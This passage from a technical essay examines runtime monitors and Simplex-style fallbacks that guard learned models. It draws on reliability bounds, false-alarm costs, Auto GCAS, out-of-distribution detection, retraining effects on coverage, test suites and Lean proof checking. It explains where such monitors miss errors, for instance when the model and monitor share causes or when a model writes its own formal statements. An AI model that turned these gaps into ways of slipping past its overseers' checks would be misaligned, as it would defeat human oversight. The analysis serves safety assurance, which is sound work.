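The bound also leaves out causes that affect both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these, so the bound becomes approximately C + p_A · p_B. They suggest a value of 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommended for claims about common-cause failures. In the example, the total is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both p_A and p_B fell to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Once the product is much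 smaller than C, engineers can lower the total substantially only by reducing the shared causes.

Assessors cannot measure p_B directly, so they have to judge it from evidence such as the simplicity of the design, mathematical proofs and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. A proof that a program meets its specification is not enough, because the specification may be wrong. If the final tests reveal even one failure, the channel is certainly imperfect and engineers have to replace it.

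Assessors may also find it hard to judge the two channels separately. If the main channel fails a test, they may doubt that its developers understood the requirements, and so doubt the second channel too. Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed allowing for this by adding the doubts about the two channels. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure is below 10⁻⁸. The later *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a "quasi-perfect" second channel.

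For the steering vehicle, the sensor raises a further problem. The braking program might be perfect, but the radar could still miss a plastic barrier. Littlewood and Rushby point out that how well a monitored property matches the real danger varies between demands, so the idea of perfection does not apply to it. Let *m* be the probability that the radar misses the obstacle on a demand where the network fails. Then

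P(system fails) ≤ p_A · (p_B + m)

If *m* is also 1%, the bound in the first example doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵, before C is added. Engineers have to measure *m* on the demands that are hard for the network, because the radar's average miss rate could be much lower. The possibility of perfection removes the dependence between the two programs, but not the dependence between the camera and the radar.

### When there is no simple rule

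The main objection to this approach is that many learned models do work that no simple rule can check. A program that could reliably check an image for pedestrians could replace the network that detects them. No short rule can decide whether a page of medical advice is true. Crenshaw accepts this limit and says that Simplex is useless for problems that cannot be divided into a minimal set of features and desirable extras. For these tasks, the monitor may have to be another learned model, which can share the first model's errors.

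One reply is to have the monitor answer a simpler question than the model does. A vehicle can avoid hitting a pedestrian by detecting that something solid is in its path, without recognising it as a person. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, the part of a vehicle's software that detects its surroundings, as well as to control. But a check for solid objects gives no warning that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. It may also make the vehicle brake for a drifting plastic bag, which a good network would recognise as harmless.

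Another option is to limit what the model can do, without judging its reasoning. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that gives patients more painkiller when they press a button. Too much could kill them, and nobody can verify a patient the way engineers verify software, yet the whole system has to be safe. The pump can ensure this by limiting the dose per hour, whatever the patient's reason for pressing the button. The same approach would help the technician who asks a language model whether the factory press is safe to reach into. No simple rule can check the model's answer, but a lock could keep the guard closed until a gauge shows that the hydraulic pressure is gone.

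Limits like these work only if the harm has to pass through something that engineers control. If the technician's machine has no lock, nothing stops a wrong answer from causing an injury. A limit also allows every harmful action that stays within it. The pump would still deliver a dose below the limit to a patient allergic to the drug.

The remaining option is a learned monitor that shares as little as possible with the main model. It may use a different sensor, be trained on separately collected data, and check something different, such as whether a steering angle leads off the road. Such a monitor could still prevent many failures. But if engineers know that it sometimes misses them, p_B is 1, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound is no lower than the main model's failure rate. Any claim of a lower combined failure rate has to come from measuring how often the two fail together.

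### The cost of false alarms

A monitor adds a new kind of failure, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues saw this with a self-driving golf cart that combined a camera-based neural network, distance measurements from a stereo camera, and a lidar. In laboratory tests, the system sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close. A single such error made the cart brake, and it then had to stop completely before it could accelerate again.

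Even a low false-alarm rate can cause many unnecessary stops when a monitor makes many checks. At ten checks per second, the steering vehicle's monitor makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million caused a false alarm, each vehicle would stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 360 such stops a day.

The golf cart's engineers proposed braking only after several consecutive signals. This prevents alarms caused by momentary noise, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a steel plate in the road. Waiting for three consecutive signals would also delay the steering vehicle's monitor by 0.2 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 2 of the 3 metres it has for stopping before the barrier. A filter can also introduce new flaws, as the rule for ignoring brief spikes did on Qantas 72.

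Littlewood and Rushby estimate how reliable a monitor has to be at catching failures and at avoiding false alarms. A dangerous failure gets through only if the main channel fails and the monitor misses it, so even a monitor with a 10⁻³ probability of having a flaw that makes it miss failures reduces the risk considerably. False alarms come from the monitor alone. If they are dangerous, the probability of a flaw that causes them may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, although testing that shows such alarms to be rare can relax this requirement.

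False alarms can also be most likely when they do the most harm. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and so as a sign that the system carrying the data had failed. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, but the monitor reset the system, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had not allowed for such a violent movement. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution, and suggest alternatives such as checksums, which reveal whether data has changed in transit.

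Choosing a better property to monitor can reduce both false alarms and missed failures. For the A340 that ran short of fuel, Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier than checking for a low level in the engines' tanks, and they think it unlikely to cause false alarms.

### When the fallback is unsafe

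An intervention helps only if the fallback is safer than continuing. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, the simple controller often just halts the machine. Halting can cause problems too, as it did when robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's streets.

False alarms make an unsafe fallback worse. Suppose a monitor stops a vehicle 100 times for every collision it prevents. If one stop in 1,000 causes a collision, the monitor causes one collision for every ten it prevents, a clear benefit. If one stop in 50 causes a collision, as might happen on a busy motorway, the monitor causes two collisions for every one it prevents, and the vehicle would be safer without it.

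The fallback can also share faults with the main channel. To brake in lane, the simple controller must know where the lane is. If it gets this information from the steering network, it will also follow the scars at the road works while braking. It could brake in a straight line instead, but on a bend that would take the vehicle out of its lane. A fallback therefore needs the same check for shared causes of failure as the monitor.

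*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* emphasises that Simplex does not require the fallback controller to be equivalent to the main one. A vehicle's fallback might only be able to drive slowly to the hard shoulder. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, some designs combine several fallbacks, which reduces the need for caution. A vehicle that can either pull over or brake hard could brake hard only when it has no time to pull over.

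### What safety standards ask for

Aviation guidance already supports pairing a complex channel with a simpler monitor. It assigns software to levels by how rigorously developers must build and check it, with Level A the most demanding. Littlewood and Rushby report that the aircraft guideline ARP4754 allowed a system to reach Level A by combining a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. Sha describes a similar arrangement, where a Level A autopilot accepts commands from a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify above Level C.

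These software levels come from DO-178B, which DO-178C replaced in 2011. Both were written for conventional programs, and Delseny and colleagues warn that learned models raise problems that could keep them out of certified systems. EASA, the European aviation regulator, addressed some of these problems in a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue, published in 2024, gives non-binding guidance on systems that assist people or work alongside them.

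The US nuclear regulator's report NUREG/CR-6303 (1994) distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. These largely match the shared causes listed above, except that training data has no category of its own. A later report, NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), sets out strategies for combining different kinds of diversity.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The older standard ISO 26262 covers vehicles' electronic systems in general. For software with the strictest safety requirements, it highly recommends "diverse design" as a way to detect errors. It is unclear from that phrase alone what must differ between the two designs, or whether they may share a specification.

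## Tests of monitors built differently from the model

A monitor's value depends on its coverage, the share of the model's dangerous errors that it catches in time. The model and monitor fail together on the rest. Testers have to measure coverage on demands where the model fails, as with the radar that checks the steering network, because the monitor may miss a far larger share of those demands than of demands in general.

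### Physics-based monitors over neural controllers

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, simulated a small rover that a neural network drives to a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover has 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. Ten times a second, a monitor predicts the result of the network's next command and accepts the command only if, afterwards,

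nearest sensor reading ≥ braking distance + 0.2 m + 0.01 m

The 0.2 metres is a safety margin, and the 0.01 metres allows for obstacles that stick out between two sensor beams. At top speed the braking distance is also 0.2 metres, so the rover must stay at least 0.41 metres from any obstacle. If a command would break this rule, a simple fallback controller stops the rover, turns it in a random safe direction and drives it until there is enough space to return control to the network.

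The monitor intervened in only 456 of 10,000 runs, but its interventions added a lot of time. The fallback drove for about 16 seconds on average in those runs, while an average run by the network alone lasted about 14 seconds.

The experiment did not measure joint failure. Phan and colleagues argue that the rover is safe by design, because the fallback can stop it in time from any state the monitor allows. This holds only if the sensors are right and the monitor predicts the rover's motion correctly, and both were true by assumption in the simulation. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, since the network might have swerved in time in some of the 456 runs.

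Phan and colleagues also used the interventions to retrain the network. After retraining, it broke the rule in 8 of 1,000 test runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865. In a second simulation, a deliberately undertrained network controlled a diabetic patient's insulin pump, and the fallback was to switch the pump off. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600.

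A monitor that corrects a network during training can leave the network dependent on it. In a third simulation, networks learned to balance a rod. Some learned from safe commands that the system substituted for their dangerous ones, while others received a penalty for each dangerous command. When Phan and colleagues tested them from 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on substituted commands issued a dangerous command every time, and those trained with penalties never did.

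Later designs relax some of the requirements. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the fallback's commands during operation, so engineers don't have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. In a case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applies a similar design to a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. The monitor took over only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, which suggests few unnecessary interventions. Both designs rely on mathematical proofs, so their safety in service depends on how well the equations describe the real machine.

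### Aircraft that steer by camera

In Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the learned model is a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft. It estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance in other ways:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's movements from GPS velocity signals.
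- The vision monitor finds the centre line in the camera image by detecting edges and patterns.
- The inertial monitor adds up measurements of acceleration, and the system uses it when the other two are unavailable.

The system uses the estimate from whichever monitor has the highest confidence. If the system predicts that the aircraft will stray too far, it slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

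Cofer and his team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, deliberately trained the network badly, first using only morning images and running it at four in the afternoon, then using only afternoon images and running it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. A copy of the network would have had the same gap in its training, so the demonstration shows that a different kind of monitor can catch errors a copy would repeat. But Cofer doesn't report a joint failure rate or the monitors' own error rates.

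The three monitors are also not fully independent of the network or of one another. The vision monitor uses camera images, as the network does. The system uses the vision monitor's estimate to correct the GPS monitor's position and starts the inertial monitor from the better of the other two estimates. A misleading line on the ground could therefore cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor. The vision monitor's error could then spread to the other two monitors, and changing the time of day does not test for this.

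*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from GPS receivers to landing by camera. A receiver with signals from more satellites than it needs can test whether they all fit one position. The landing system applies the same test to features that a network detects in an image, using the network's estimate of the uncertainty in each. This can reveal one misplaced feature, but it would probably not help if the network mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway, because the features would still fit together.

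### A monitor for pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in F-16 fighters pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. It has a service record, but it guards against errors by a human pilot rather than by a learned model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An alarm is of little use to an unconscious pilot, so the monitor must be able to fly the aircraft itself.

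The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

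The number of saves does not confirm the 98% figure, because it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. Even if there were no such crashes, 12 saves would show with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least 78%. Showing 98% would take about 150 saves without a miss. The saves are still good evidence that the system is useful, since each one probably prevented the loss of an aircraft.

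False alarms would be a serious problem for pilots who fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which operates most of the US Air Force's fighters, lists as one of the design rules that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. However, neither this rule nor the counts of saves shows how often false alarms occur.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

When no simple rule can check an output, engineers can train a monitor to recognise inputs unlike the model's training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The monitor's task differs from the model's, but it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so rejecting it is a false alarm. A model may also fail on a familiar input, and the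 monitor will let that error through.

One of their examples is a network that classifies small photographs from CIFAR-10. It is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images, and its accuracy falls as the images are made brighter. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of ordinary and brightened images, and a perfect detector rejects every brightened image and no others. The table shows the result, calculated from the published accuracies.

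| Brightness factor | Network's accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 55% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 38% |

The detector performs its own task perfectly in every row, yet it misses between 9% and 24% of the network's errors. It would miss far more of them if brightened images were rare. If only 1% of images had a brightness factor of 3, it would catch about 7% of the errors, because nearly all the errors would occur on ordinary images.

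Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors in 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, median coverage was below 93%. These scenarios produced no false alarms, because no answer the network could give was right. Coverage was lower for images that were brightened, blurred, pixelated or deliberately altered to fool the network.

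They also tested six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of values that training images produce in a late layer of the network, and rejects the network's answer when a new image's values fall outside that range. On average, it caught 75% of the network's errors, and 68% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Leaving out the training images that the network misclassified raised the share of errors caught to 77% and barely changed the share of rejections that were justified. The researchers checked the monitor on the network's actual errors, so these figures measure joint failure. But the test sets contained many altered images, so the figures don't predict what share of errors the monitor would catch in service.

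The monitor that was best at detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best at detecting the model's errors, so Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, as does *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies it to camera-based landing.

Engineers can test a monitor only on the inputs they have. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they can measure a detector's false-alarm rate on normal data, but not its absolute detection rate, because they have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar. They can still compare detectors on particular test sets. A narrower check is easier to assess. Suppose a model is approved only for Germany, and half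 of all uses outside its approved conditions occur abroad. A location check that detects 99% of uses abroad would catch 49.5% of all unapproved uses.

Monitors like Outside-the-Box also depend on the network's own internal values. If the steering network responds to the scars of old lane markings as it does to paint, those values may look normal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which rejects a landing network's output unless the image has activated the internal features that the network needs for a good estimate. This could catch a confident estimate made without those features, but it may miss a case where the wrong object activates them.

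### How retraining changes a monitor's coverage

A monitor's coverage can change even when engineers don't change the monitor. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports a test of this in the CARLA driving simulator. The researchers saved a neural driver at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor, a conventional program that uses lidar to track objects and brakes if the car is too close to one to stop in time.

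Each driver attempted 2,400 trips without the monitor, covering four levels of traffic. A trip ended at the destination or at the first crash. The researchers then replayed the same trip with the monitor and let it brake only during the last two seconds before the crash. They counted earlier alerts as false alarms but did not let them stop the car, because braking earlier would have changed the events that followed. The results below are for the lightest traffic.

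| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor | False alarms per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.23 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.12 | 0.6% |

The monitor made every driver safer. But between stages 2 and 5, the driver's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, while its crash rate with the monitor hardly changed, because the monitor caught a smaller share of the remaining errors. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the stage 5 driver crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 driver without the monitor, but 18% more often with it.

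A monitor's coverage can fall because training removes crashes that the monitor easily prevents or because it adds crashes that the monitor rarely prevents. Only the second makes the car more dangerous. Suppose a driver causes 80 crashes that are easy for the monitor to prevent and 20 that are hard. If the monitor prevents 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, its coverage is 76% and 24 crashes remain. If training then removes 60 of the easy crashes, coverage falls to 55%, but the car is safer because only 18 crashes remain. If training also adds 10 hard crashes, coverage falls to 48% and 26 crashes remain, more than before training. Training that only removes errors cannot increase the number of remaining crashes, so the higher crash rate at stage 5 suggests that the driver had begun to make new errors that the monitor could not correct, though some of the difference could be chance.

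Terrosi and colleagues measured how often the model and monitor failed together, and their results show that estimates from separate tests can be too low. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the stage 5 car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre with the monitor. Combining the stage 5 driver's crash rate with the monitor's coverage at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. Engineers therefore need to test the model and monitor together after every retraining.

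The car was far less safe than any real product, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. At ten checks per second, a false alarm rate of 0.6% means between three and four false alerts a minute, but several in a row may have the same cause, and some may have been correct warnings that came early. None of these alerts could trigger braking, so the experiment leaves out any crashes that braking on a false alert would have caused.

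Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training the driver on a monitor's alerts would make the loss of coverage worse. Phan and colleagues trained their rover this way, but their simulated monitor could not miss an error. A real monitor can, and a network trained on its alerts gets no signal about the errors the monitor misses. Those errors could then make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

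### Test suites

Engineers can check some outputs exactly. When a model writes a program, for example, they can run it on inputs with known right answers. A test suite like this doesn't depend on how the model wrote the program, so it can catch errors that several models share, but only on the inputs it contains.

In the coding-agent experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 21 of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance test were faulty. These are joint failures, because the program was wrong and the test missed the fault. The circle mistake caused failures so rarely that 200 random tests have only an 8% chance of exposing it, and about 11,000 tests are needed for a 99% chance. False alarms should be rare as long as the expected answers are right.

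The expected answers must come from a source other than the model. If the model that confused the two circles also writes the tests, it will probably use the wrong circle to calculate the expected answers too. The program will then pass, and the tests will be no better at catching the error than a second copy of the model.

### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every case at once. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a finished proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers, so their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. If a model wrote the sum as 2mn, the kernel would reject the step, however convincing the surrounding explanation was.

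The kernel shares almost nothing with a language model that writes proofs. It has no weights or training data, and it only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that a machine can check the proof again, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check on another computer. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for people to examine closely. It comes close to the simple, possibly perfect second channel that Littlewood and Rushby describe.

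The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model writes this in Lean but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is very short, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel would correctly accept it, although it proves nothing about primes.

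A model that writes both the proof and the formal statement can therefore make an error the kernel will not detect. This arrangement is already in use. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found ten new results in 2026 also wrote their Lean versions. A person, or a program that did not write the proof, can compare the formal statement with the intended theorem. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but the checker must also check the definitions it uses.

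Without a formal proof, checking depends on experts. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, which acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether they are correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably right, and that experts found an error in one attempt that the company had been confident about.

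OpenAI's next large release combined both kinds of checking. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

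The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. The kernel normally catches sign errors, but it is unclear whether any of the three had a Lean version. The withdrawals also do not give an error rate, because readers had had only a day to look for mistakes.

A joint failure in this collection would be a result that the kernel accepted even though its formal statement was wrong. To measure how often this happens, experts would have to compare a sample of the Lean statements with the theorems in the manuscripts. The published figures give only the number of results that have Lean versions. False alarms are less of a concern, because the kernel can reject a sound argument only when its Lean version is incomplete or wrong, and the author can then repair that version. The greater burden is writing the proofs in Lean, which had not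 yet been done for more than half of the main results.

A correct proof may also be less original than it seems. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of the ten earlier results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, so mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new and important.
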